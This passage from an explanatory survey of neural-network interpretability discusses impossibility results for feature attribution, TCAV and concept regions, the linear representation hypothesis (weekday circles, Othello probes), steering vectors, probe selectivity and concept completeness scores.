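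*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more worrying result, that some popular methods fail in the very neighbourhood the reader asks about. The result covers every method with two properties. First, the scores of all the variables add up to f(x) − E f(X), the network's output minus its average output over a baseline, which is a set of comparison inputs such as the training data. Second, if the model is a sum of separate curves, one for each variable, then a variable's score depends only on its own curve. SHAP (the usual name for methods that compute Shapley values) and integrated gradients have both properties, but plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME don't.

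The problem arises even in models with a single variable. Suppose two models score loan applicants only by income, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The baseline incomes are spread evenly across that scale, and the applicant's income is 0.5.

- **Model A** outputs 0.4 for incomes up to 0.4. Its output then rises steadily to 0.6 at an income of 0.6, and beyond that it has slope s.
- **Model B** outputs 0.6 for incomes up to 0.4. Its output then falls steadily to 0.4 at an income of 0.6, and beyond that it also has slope s.

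Both models give this applicant 0.5, and both have an average output of 0.5 + 0.08s. The score for income is therefore −0.08s in both. If s is −1, the score is +0.08, even though a small rise in income would help the applicant under model A and hurt them under model B. The score depends entirely on how the models treat people with incomes above 0.6.

The general theorem treats the reader as running a statistical test that uses a variable's score to choose between two descriptions of the network, such as "the output rises with this variable" and "the output falls". Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct choice among all networks that fit the first description, and sensitivity is the lowest among all that fit the second. The theorem is that specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity, whatever rule the reader uses. Flipping a coin reaches this limit, with ½ for both.

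The theorem has two main premises. The baseline must include inputs outside the neighbourhood, and the class of possible networks must include ones that combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with straight lines outside it. Moderately sized networks of max(0, ·) units meet the second condition. As in the loan example, the proof adjusts the slope outside the neighbourhood until two networks with opposite behaviour inside it have the same score. The result may not apply to a reader who knows more about the network, for example that it is linear.

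A score of zero does not show that a feature has no effect on a model's output. Income has a score of zero in both models A and B when s is 0, yet small changes in this applicant's income change the output of both. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival.

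The plain gradient gives the correct slopes in the loan example, 1 for model A and −1 for model B. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for small enough changes, the gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to a variable. SHAP and integrated gradients can fail to show this, however small the changes are, because their scores still depend on the baseline.

These results concern the worst case, but failures can also be common on average. Bilodeau and colleagues took models of the form axⁿ − x, drew a from a standard normal distribution and compared the sign of the score at x = 1 with the sign of the slope there. If x averages zero and xⁿ averages m over the baseline, the slope is positive when a > 1/n and the score is positive when a > 1/(1 − m). When m is between ½ and 1, the signs disagree for at least 28% of the models.

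### Tests on trained networks, and direct queries

The same paper tests attribution methods on networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. For each dataset, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks and computed attribution scores for 20 inputs. They used the scores to predict whether raising a variable would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the variable. They checked these predictions by changing each variable by up to 10% of its range and running the network.

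SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better than guessing on the tables, but every method was close to guessing on the images. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that the networks for tables had learned simpler functions, which made gradients a better guide to how those networks behaved near a given input.

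Part of the failure on the first task probably comes from the test's assumption that a higher score is evidence that raising the variable will raise the output. For a linear model, a SHAP score is the variable's weight times its value minus the baseline average, with the subtraction done first, so a variable with a positive weight gets a negative score whenever its value is below average. If values fall above and below the average equally often, this test does no better than chance even on a linear model. This would also explain why integrated gradients generally did better with each variable's minimum as the baseline than with its average, since no value is below the minimum. The test matches how people use these scores in published applications, so the experiments are good evidence against that practice, but weaker evidence that the scores contain no useful information about trained networks.

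The image tests also treated every pixel as a separate variable. A single pixel rarely has much effect on an image classifier's output, so the results may not apply to explanations that score whole patches.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the network directly. Suppose the question is whether any change to a variable within a range of width δ moves the output by at least ε. If the output can't change faster than some rate L, any such effect must occupy a minimum share of the range, so random queries will eventually find it. The probability of missing it after n queries is (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ, and there are no false alarms. If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, for example, 22 queries find the effect with a probability of 90%.

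SHAP and integrated gradients can fail to distinguish two models even when the rate of change is limited. Models A and B never have a slope steeper than 1 when s is between −1 and 1, but each method still gives them identical scores.

The number of direct queries needed rises exponentially with the number of variables that change together. For a watermark of ten pixels and a network with L = 1, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 queries would detect a 1% change in output from a 5% change in the pixels more than 90% of the time. That is practical for a small network and a single question, but would quickly become impractical for larger groups of pixels.

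### When an explanation is informative

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what a reader can learn from an explanation beyond the output itself. The answer depends on what the reader already knows, which they represent as a class F of functions that the network might be. Once the reader has seen the output at x₀, and then the explanation, two smaller classes remain:

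- **F_predict** contains every function in F with the same output at x₀ as the network.
- **F_explain** contains every function in F_predict that also has the same explanation at x₀.

The explanation is informative if, for some sample size, there is a positive probability that the functions in F_explain can produce fewer combinations of outputs than those in F_predict on a random sample of other inputs. If that probability is zero for every sample size, the explanation gives the reader no new information about other inputs. Even a perfectly faithful explanation can be uninformative, for example if it only repeats the output.

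For a linear model, the output and gradient at one input determine the whole function. But adding 0.005 × sin(1000x) to a function changes its slope at x = 0 by 5 while changing its output by at most 0.005 anywhere. A reader who can't rule out such tiny wiggles learns nothing from the slope, even if the function is almost exactly a straight line.

Günther and colleagues prove that the same is true for the class of all differentiable functions. Suppose a function g in this class has the same output as the network at x₀. For any finite sample of other inputs, some small ball around x₀ almost certainly contains none of the sample. We can replace g with the network's own function inside a smaller ball and join the two functions smoothly between the balls. The new function has the network's gradient at x₀ and g's outputs on the whole sample, so the gradient doesn't rule out any combination of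 outputs on the sample. Limiting how steep the functions can be doesn't change this, because the gradient can still change direction arbitrarily fast.

A gradient is informative about other inputs if there is also a limit on how fast it can change. If the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, the straight-line prediction from x₀ to another input y is off by at most (β/2)‖y − x₀‖². For example, if the output at x₀ rises at a rate of 2 in some direction and β is 4, a step of 0.5 in that direction raises the output by 1, give or take 0.5. Any step shorter than 1 in that direction is certain to raise the output.

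The limit doesn't have to hold everywhere. Günther and colleagues also consider explanations that report a radius around the input and a limit on how fast the gradient changes inside it. Such explanations are informative even for the class of functions with only a limit on steepness. For a network made of max(0, ·) units, the distance to the edge of the linear region would also be enough, because the gradient is constant inside the region. In the AND network, the edge is about 0.35 from (1, 1), so a reader who knows this can use the gradient for any smaller change.

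SHAP has a similar problem with very flexible models. Günther and colleagues consider models that add up a separate function of each variable, where each function can be a decision tree of any depth. SHAP gives exactly the right contribution for each variable at the explained input, but it is uninformative because the trees can give any output at other inputs. SHAP is informative for single decision trees of limited depth. If the depth is unlimited, collecting more explanations doesn't help, however large the finite number.

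The definition counts an explanation as informative only if it rules out some behaviour with certainty. This is strict, because a reader who thinks wild functions are unlikely rather than impossible could reasonably learn from a gradient that the definition calls uninformative. The definition is also very lenient, because ruling out behaviour in a tiny region is enough. Günther and colleagues therefore treat being informative as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be useful. They also accept that uninformative explanations can help with debugging and exploring data, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm.

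### Whether a simpler explanation has to be wrong

Rudin (2018) argues more generally in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explanations of black-box models "must be wrong". An explanation that reproduced everything the model computes would be equal to the model, and people could use it instead. Any other explanation is wrong for some inputs. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, so Rudin concludes that people can trust neither the explanation nor the model. For decisions such as bail and parole, she recommends replacing the black box with a model that people can read.

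The first half of this argument is correct, but an explanation that is wrong for some inputs can still be right for the case at hand. The problem with 90% agreement is that the reader doesn't know which cases are in the other 10%. If the explanation comes with a radius within which it is reliable, as Günther and colleagues propose, the reader knows which nearby inputs it holds for.

Philosophers of science have objected that an inaccurate explanation can still be useful. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) compares LIME to idealised scientific models, which deliberately misrepresent what they describe. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as points that don't attract each other, but it still helps people understand real gases. Fleisher argues that an explanation can likewise help people understand a network without matching it perfectly or computing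 its answers in a similar way. In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) agrees that science has never required explanations to be strictly true, but she finds that the leading attribution and counterfactual methods currently fail as idealisations.

The comparison with physics only partly supports these explanations. Physicists know that the ideal gas law is accurate at low pressure and inaccurate when a gas is close to condensing. LIME's users usually don't know where its approximation of a particular network is accurate, and the theorems show that they can't find out from the explanation alone.

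One of Rudin's examples is a good test for both sides because it has a clear purpose. COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race as a variable to COMPAS scores, and concluded that COMPAS depends on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be non-linear and may not depend on race beyond race's correlation with age and criminal history.

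A made-up case with four defendants shows how a linear model could go wrong in this way. Two defendants are in group 0 and have 0 and 2 previous arrests. The other two are in group 1 and have 1 previous arrest each. A risk model ignores the group and outputs max(0, arrests − 1), which gives scores of 0 and 1 in group 0 and two scores of 0 in group 1. The weighted sum ½ × arrests − ½ × group reproduces all four scores exactly. The group gets a large weight because a linear function of arrests alone can't reproduce the bend in the risk model.

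This weighted sum matches the risk model's scores perfectly on the four defendants, so it accurately describes how their scores differ, but it is badly misleading about whether the model uses the group. Rudin herself notes that an explanation can closely match a model's predictions while using completely different variables. This is a stronger argument than the one about 90% agreement. It also means that anyone who defends the explanation as an idealisation needs evidence that the simplification doesn't affect the answer to the question being asked.

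In the made-up case, that evidence is easy to get. Changing a defendant's group but not the arrests never changes the score. A weighted sum fitted to all six combinations of group and arrests would also give the group a weight of zero. Such checks are hard for outsiders to run on COMPAS because it is proprietary. Rudin suggests calling such explanations "trends" or "summaries of predictions", which would at least discourage readers from drawing conclusions about how a model works.

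She prefers to replace the black box. A list of three rules that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. A court therefore has little apparent reason to prefer COMPAS. Fleisher points out that many developers consider deep networks significantly more accurate for tasks such as image recognition and translation. People will probably keep using networks for those tasks, and will still need to explain them.

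### From worst cases to trained networks

Some trained networks compute functions simple enough for a weighted sum to fit well, although the theorems allow for any function in a class. Plain gradients and LIME did well in some of Bilodeau and colleagues' tests on tabular data. In such cases the networks seem to be far better behaved than the functions in the proofs.

A reader usually doesn't know in advance how far from an input a linear explanation stays accurate. If a network has smooth units and a known limit on its weights, its curvature is also limited, so in principle its gradient constrains its nearby behaviour. But limits calculated from the weights can be far too loose to be useful. For example, if each of ten layers can at most double the size of a change, the calculated limit for the whole network is a factor of 1,024, even though the actual factor on realistic inputs may be close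 to 1.

There is more reason to worry about image classifiers, because adversarial examples show that an ordinary classifier's output can change quickly close to real photographs. Günther and colleagues point to earlier findings that the gradients of such networks often look like noise, while the gradients of networks trained to resist small alterations often make sense to people. They consider this consistent with their theorem but leave a closer study of images to future work. The findings are only suggestive, because a gradient that makes sense to a person may still be uninformative. Some of the networks that resist small alterations are designed to limit how steeply their output can change, but the theorem requires more than that limit.

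A reader can check the explanation in practice by computing the gradient at many inputs near the one being explained. If the gradient hardly changes, large departures from linearity are less likely, but a finite number of checks can't rule them out without a limit on how fast the gradient can change. This kind of evidence doesn't count under Günther and colleagues' definition, and they leave a version based on high probability to future research.

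## Whether concepts are straight-line directions inside a network

Methods that test whether a network uses a concept such as "striped" treat the concept as a direction in the activation space of an inner layer. They measure how the output changes along that direction, so they also rely on linear approximations, but at that layer rather than at the input.

### Testing a concept with a direction

TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), the method of Kim and colleagues, tests whether stripes matter to the "zebra" label as follows:

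1. The user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. In one test, 30 pictures per concept from a search engine were enough.
2. The network turns each picture into an activation at a chosen layer, and a linear classifier learns to separate the striped activations from the random ones. The boundary between them is flat, like a line in two dimensions or a plane in three.
3. The concept activation vector v is the vector of length 1 at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the striped side.
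4. Let f(x) be the activation for a zebra picture x, and let h be the function by which the remaining layers turn an activation into a zebra score. The sensitivity to stripes is S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v, the rate at which the zebra score rises as the activation moves along v.
5. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive.

Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces some vector v. If a layer has more units than there are pictures, a flat boundary can almost always separate the pictures perfectly, however the user labels them. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. They discarded a high score for "dotted" on zebra pictures in one layer because it failed this test.

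On the captioned photographs, where people learned almost nothing from saliency maps, TCAV scores closely matched how much each network relied on the picture or the caption. Kim and colleagues also tested a network that grades diabetic eye disease. For mild cases, it had a fairly high TCAV score for a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with the next grade up, and the network did often grade mild cases one level too high.

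TCAV assumes linearity twice. The classifier assumes that a flat boundary separates striped things from other things. The derivative S(x), like any gradient, may describe how the network responds only to movements along v that are too small to add visible stripes. The TCAV score also ignores the size of S(x), so a concept with a tiny effect on every zebra picture scores as high as one with a large effect.

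### Concepts as regions

*Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) argues that there is no reason to expect a flat boundary between examples that have a concept and examples that don't, because nobody trained the network to separate them. The paper's example is a network that tells tigers, lions, cows and zebras apart. Suppose their activations lie near the four corners of a square, with tigers opposite zebras. A straight line can cut off any one corner, so a linear final layer can recognise all four animals. But the striped animals are at opposite corners, as in XOR, so any straight line meant to separate striped from unstriped animals puts at least one of the four on the wrong side.

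Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the flat boundary with a curved one, which can enclose several separate clusters. The concept is then a region of activation space rather than a direction. Their score for stripes and zebras is the share of zebra pictures whose activations fall inside the "striped" region.

They tested this on networks that classify handwritten digits, heartbeats and bird species, with 200 examples of each concept and 200 counterexamples. Curved boundaries classified new examples much more accurately than flat ones, especially in the deeper layers. The region scores also agreed better than TCAV's with human annotations of how many members of each class have each concept. The correlation was 1.00 for digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds, compared with 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for TCAV.

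The comparison with annotations is a little unfair to TCAV. A region score estimates how common a concept is within a class, whereas TCAV measures whether the output responds to the concept. If every cow in a collection stands on grass, the "grass" region will contain every cow, whether or not the network uses grass to recognise cows. Region scores therefore avoid both linear assumptions, but they no longer support the claim that the network said "zebra" because of the stripes. (An appendix extends the idea of concept vectors to curved boundaries, but these scores don't use it.)

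Flat boundaries are sometimes enough to identify a concept. Crabbé and van der Schaar also trained a network on the records of 171,942 men with prostate cancer to predict who would die of it. The network never received as inputs the five grades into which doctors sort such cancers, but flat boundaries in its activation space identified each grade with 90% to 100% accuracy.

### Three versions of one hypothesis

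The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent features as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) found 447 papers from 2025 that use the term, up from two in 2022. Researchers use the term differently, and the survey distinguishes three versions of the hypothesis.

The strong version is that all the features a network uses are directions, so a single counterexample refutes it. The weak version is that some features are directions. A few examples can confirm it, but no counterexample can refute it, because it allows for features that aren't directions.

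The causal version is about concepts that can be defined by pairs, such as king and queen or man and woman. It claims that the differences within all of a concept's pairs share a direction, that a linear probe (a small model trained to read a property from activations, like the linear classifier in TCAV) can read the concept, and that adding a vector to the activation changes the concept in the output. If any of these claims fails for a concept, the causal version is false for that concept. The theory behind this version covers only a network's last layer, and it doesn't extend naturally to concepts without an opposite, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

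Lee and colleagues conclude that it makes little sense to ask whether the hypothesis is true in general. A testable claim must specify the network, layer, feature and set of inputs, and whether the feature can merely be read linearly or the rest of the network also uses it. This last distinction matters because a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the feature.

The best evidence for linear directions comes from changing a network's activations along them. Anthropic researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which learns a long list of directions from a network's activations, to find a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. Increasing the activation along that direction made the model write about the bridge. Other researchers have found directions in Llama 2 for gender, translation from English to French, and going from a country to its capital.

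But linear structure is inconsistent even for simple relations. The same work on Llama 2 found no direction for going from a part to its whole. According to the survey, Merullo and colleagues found linear relations for pairs that often appear together in the training data, such as countries and capitals, but not for rarer ones, such as companies and their chief executives. An older set of word vectors solved 75% of analogies on one test but fewer than 30% on a larger one.

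The survey also lists features that don't fit a single direction. Several language models represent the numbers in two-digit additions along a spiral. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, represents a token's position in concentric layers. A weighted sum can't identify a point's layer, because points on opposite sides of the same layer get opposite values relative to the centre. Results like these refute the strong version if it means that each feature has a single direction.

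### Seven days in a circle

The days of the week are the best-known counterexample. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B's activations for the seven days lie in order around a circle, as do those for the months. A single direction can't represent this order because the week repeats, with Monday following Sunday.

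They then tested whether models use the circle, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. Engels and colleagues moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 weekday and 10 month questions correctly, so a circle can exist without helping a model do this arithmetic.

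Calling the circle of days "non-linear" can be misleading, because this means only that it needs two dimensions, and Engels and colleagues agree that it is linear in the sense that it lies in a flat plane. If n is the number of the day, its place on the circle has the coordinates cos(2πn/7) and sin(2πn/7), and a linear probe can read each of them. A straight line can also separate any one of the seven points from the others, so a TCAV-style classifier for "Monday" would work well without revealing that the days form a circle.

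Engels and colleagues also suggested that the circle represents time continuously, because phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved Monday's activation towards Sunday's. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found little support for this in Llama 3.1 8B. Neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart on the circle, but stating a clock time moved a day by at most 6.3°. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", had effects of similar size.

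Gupta and colleagues also moved the activation for a day halfway towards the activation for the next day and asked the model to predict a time, with prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". The predicted time changed by at most about a minute. A shift of the same size in a direction outside the circle's plane made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. So the model represents the time of day, but not as positions between the days on the circle.

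When Gupta and colleagues moved an early-layer activation around the circle at constant speed, the model's output changed in steps, barely changing near each day and changing quickly in between. Researchers draw the circle by fitting a smooth curve through seven points, and these results suggest that only the regions around those points carry meaning in the model. Gupta and colleagues caution that weekdays are discrete, so a continuous property such as colour might behave differently. They also cite a 2026 paper in which Feucht and colleagues found that Llama uses base-10 addition, rather than the circle, for sums about cyclic concepts. It is therefore unclear how much of the calendar arithmetic depends on the circle.

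### What linear storage allows and what linear reading costs

A feature can be stored linearly without being easy to read linearly. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate the two. Suppose a layer has d units and there are m possible features, of which at most k are active on any input. Storage is linear if the activation is a weighted sum

f = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ,

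where zⱼ is the strength of feature j and aⱼ is the direction that represents it. Reading is linear if for each feature i there is a vector bᵢ such that bᵢ · f is close to zᵢ. Substituting the sum for f gives

bᵢ · f = z₁(bᵢ · a₁) + z₂(bᵢ · a₂) + … + zₘ(bᵢ · aₘ).

The term with bᵢ · aᵢ is the desired signal, and the others are interference. A layer can store far more features than it has units because only the active ones interfere. If strengths lie between −1 and 1, keeping each overlap bᵢ · aⱼ below ε/k keeps the total error below ε. Random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so d has to grow roughly with k².

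Garg and colleagues prove that no other choice of directions does much better. For m features with at most k active at once, linear reading needs at least on the order of (k²/log k) · log(m/k) units, and on the order of k² log m units are enough. A classical result from signal processing shows that non-linear reading needs only about k log(m/k). Doubling the number of active features therefore about doubles the units needed for non-linear reading, but nearly quadruples those needed for linear reading. Adding a threshold to the linear reader doesn't remove the need for these extra units.

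In both cases the number of units grows only with the logarithm of m, so a layer can hold exponentially many features. But if too many are active together, linear probes can fail even on features that the network stores linearly. The theorem doesn't specify the constants and requires every combination of k features to be readable, so it doesn't determine how many features an actual model holds.

Garg and colleagues also show that the direction that represents a feature can differ from the vector that reads it. TCAV uses a reading vector, the one at right angles to a classifier's boundary. Suppose a layer has two units, stripes add (1, 0) to the activation, grass adds (1, 1), and the zebra score equals the amount of grass. The vector (1, −1) reads stripes perfectly, because grass cancels out, and (0, 1) reads grass. A classifier trained to recognise stripes with the widest possible margin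 has a boundary at right angles to (1, −1). Moving along that vector adds stripes but also removes grass, so the zebra score falls on every picture. Every repetition of TCAV would therefore indicate that stripes lower the score, although the score doesn't depend on stripes. Moving along (1, 0), which adds only stripes, would correctly give a sensitivity of zero.

### Steering vectors that work only some of the time

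Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations while it runs. A common choice is the average activation on examples that show a behaviour minus the average on examples that don't. In the two-unit layer, this difference is (1, 0), the direction that adds only stripes, provided grass is equally common in both sets of pictures.

Steering vectors work on average for many behaviours, but on some inputs they have no effect or the opposite of the intended one. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied why, using Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 datasets of two-option questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. The difference in activations between each pair of contrasting examples gives one estimate of the steering direction. Steering was more reliable for behaviours where these estimates agreed and where the two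 kinds of example were well separated along the steering vector.

Braun also compared seven ways of wording the training prompts. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, so it is hard to regard any one of them as the true direction for the behaviour.

The thesis concludes that steering fails because a single direction is too simple for behaviours that a model represents non-linearly. The findings fit this explanation, but they are correlations and could have others. For example, a dataset labelled with one behaviour may mix several, each with its own direction. Estimates of the direction would then disagree because of the labelling, even if every feature were perfectly linear.

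### Black and white, mine and yours

Linear probes can do poorly because of the labels chosen, as happened with a network trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares, and each move flips the opponent's discs it traps. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes a small transformer trained to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. The network was never shown a board, but non-linear probes could read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, so the network seemed to represent the board non-linearly.

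Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with different labels. Linear probes for "black, white or empty" had an accuracy of 62% at the start of the network and at most 75% later. When the labels were "mine, yours or empty", relative to the player about to move, accuracy was 91% at the start and more than 99% in the later layers. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost identical figures and explains that, because the rules are the same for both colours, the network only needs to know which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent to find the legal moves.

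A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's. This is the XOR pattern again. Even if an activation contains both ownership and whose turn it is, a weighted sum of the two predicts the colour no better than guessing. The probes that scored 75% had therefore probably learned which squares were empty and little else. Over a whole game, slightly more than half the squares are full, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc would score about 73%.

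Nanda and colleagues then tested whether the network uses the "mine" and "yours" directions. To flip a disc, they added the relevant direction to the activation at each layer and compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the predictions averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the change. The earlier editing method, which used the non-linear probe, averaged 0.12.

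In this case, the wrong choice of concepts made the network's representation look non-linear. Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting human preconceptions onto a network, and they point out that whether a representation is linear depends on the choice of concept. For example, if a unit in a physics network holds the square of a distance, it represents distance non-linearly but represents squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law of gravity, linearly.

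If researchers may redefine a concept after seeing the activations, they can make almost any feature linear, and the strong version of the hypothesis becomes as hard to refute as the weak one. "Mine or yours" is more convincing than an arbitrary new label because the rules of the game give an independent reason for it. The board also doesn't explain everything the network does. Late in the game, the correct moves can often be read from an earlier layer than the full board can, so the network may find them without first working out the full board.

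### When a probe can find almost anything

When linear probes fail, researchers can use more flexible ones, but a flexible probe can do some of the computing itself. Suppose an activation contains a and b separately, and the network never combines them. A probe with two hidden units can compute their XOR, as the small XOR network did, and detect with perfect accuracy whether exactly one of them is present, even though the network has no such feature. Similarly, a non-linear probe on the Othello network can compute a disc's colour from its ownership and whose turn it is.

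*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes testing a probe by giving each word a random label and training the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them, so high accuracy on them is a warning that the probe may also be memorising on the real task. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random labels.

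The most selective probes tested were linear or nearly so. But probes with hidden layers were the most accurate at recovering the grammatical links between words, which suggests that some information about syntax isn't available linearly and that linear probes would miss it.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) measured selectivity in identifying parts of speech and found 41 percentage points for a linear probe and 24 for a probe with a hidden layer. The paper questions the usual interpretation of these numbers because the method assumes that activations contain no information about the random labels used for comparison. Activations do contain some, because each label depends only on the word, and the activation helps identify the word.

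Sometimes the choice of probe hardly matters. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports that probes on small networks trained to track whether a count is odd or even were at least 99.97% accurate, while control probes with shuffled labels stayed within 0.2 points of 50%. In another of the paper's comparisons, a linear probe scored 96.1% and a probe with a hidden layer scored 96.9%.

Researchers usually intervene on a network to show that it uses what a probe reads, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that interventions run into the same problem. One of the paper's tests uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". A proposed algorithm first works out the order of the names and then picks the answer. To test whether a model follows this algorithm, researchers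 train a reversible map that translates activations into new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold the order of the names. They swap those coordinates between two sentences, translate the result back into activations and check whether the model's answer changes as the algorithm predicts.

Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task passes this test on every network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations and that, at each layer, every possible output has some activation that produces it. The map can then act as a lookup table that identifies the inputs from their activations and supplies an activation that gives the predicted answer.

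In practice too, with a flexible map, the algorithm matched the answers of language models with random weights 100% of the time, although these models can't do the task. With a linear map, the match became nearly perfect only in the fully trained model, and it improved roughly in step with the model's accuracy. Linear maps sometimes did better on the test than the model did on the task, so they too may have learned part of the task.

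The flexible maps failed when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training, so testing on new names is a useful safeguard. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be. The Othello edits are harder to dismiss, because adding a fixed direction for each square has little capacity to act as a lookup table.

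## Whether a list of concepts is complete

A high TCAV score is evidence that a network's output responds to a concept, but ten concepts with high scores may still account for very little of what the network does. The most important concept might be one that nobody thought to test, like the jerseys in the basketball pictures. Researchers can't tell how much a list leaves out by testing each concept separately, so they also need a way to test the list as a whole.

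### The completeness score

One way to test a list is to discard everything in an activation except its concept scores and see how well the network can still classify. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, turned this idea into a number. They split the network at one layer, so that φ(x) is the activation for an input x and h is the rest of the network. Each concept j is a direction cⱼ of length 1, and its score is φ(x) · cⱼ. A function g takes the scores of all m concepts, written v(x), and rebuilds an activation for h to work on. The completeness of the list is

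η = (A_concepts − A_chance) / (A_network − A_chance)

Here A_network is the network's normal accuracy, A_chance is the accuracy of random guessing, and A_concepts is the accuracy of h(g(v(x))) with the best possible g. If the network's accuracy is 90%, chance is 10% and the concept scores alone give 70%, completeness is (70 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 0.75.

In practice, g is a small network with 500 hidden units, trained while h stays fixed. The measured score can therefore be too low if a better g exists. In the experiments, Yeh and colleagues also set low concept scores to zero and rescaled the rest. A later review, *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* by Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), leaves out both steps and recommends that users label more concepts when completeness is too low.

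A weakness of the formula is that it compares accuracies rather than individual answers. If the network and the concept scores each give 90% accuracy, completeness is 1, but the two could disagree on up to 20% of inputs. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how closely any function of the concept scores can reproduce the network's outputs. This is a better test of an explanation, which should account for the network's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

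### Finding concepts and dividing the credit

Yeh and colleagues also search for complete lists automatically. Their method adjusts the concept directions and g together to make the correct labels as probable as possible. Two extra terms in the objective are meant to keep the concepts understandable. One favours concepts that are close to their nearest image patches or phrases, so that a person looking at those examples sees something consistent. The other penalises similarity between concepts.

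The method then divides the completeness score among the concepts using Shapley values, which Yeh and colleagues call ConceptSHAP. The credit for concept i is

sᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] · [ η(S with i added) − η(S) ]

where S runs over every set of the other concepts. Suppose concept A alone has a completeness of 0.5, B alone has 0.3, and together they have 0.75. A adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.45 if it comes second, so its credit is 0.475. B's credit is 0.275, and the two add up to 0.75.

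Yeh and colleagues first tested the search on artificial images containing up to 15 kinds of shape, whose correct labels depended on only five of them, sometimes through XOR. Twenty people looked at the patches nearest to each discovered concept and named the shape the patches shared. They identified all five relevant shapes with the new method. They identified an average of 3.9 with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way of finding the directions in which data vary most, and 3.0 with the clustering method of Ghorbani and colleagues.

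For a network that recognises 50 kinds of animal, the search found 53 distinct concepts. They included an oval head with large black eyes, and grass, which mattered for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. For a network that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, four concepts had a completeness of 0.97. The network was right 90% of the time, so the concept scores alone gave about 89% accuracy.

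The phrases nearest to the first film concept often contained "worst" and "awful", and those nearest to the fourth often contained "excellent". The third is harder to name. Its most frequent words were "movies", "like" and "see", and Yeh and colleagues suggest that it covers discussion of the plot without direct praise or criticism. Its credit was 0.174, more than the 0.141 for "excellent". (The four credits add up to 0.90, although by definition they should add up to 0.97. Yeh and colleagues estimate them by regression, which may explain the gap.)

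The researchers tested the concepts by adding five phrases typical of one concept to the end of every test review. The average score fell from 0.52 to 0.10 with phrases from the first concept and rose to 0.68 with phrases from the fourth. This is weak evidence for the concepts, because any competent review classifier would react to extra phrases containing "awful" or "excellent".

### Complete lists that nobody understands

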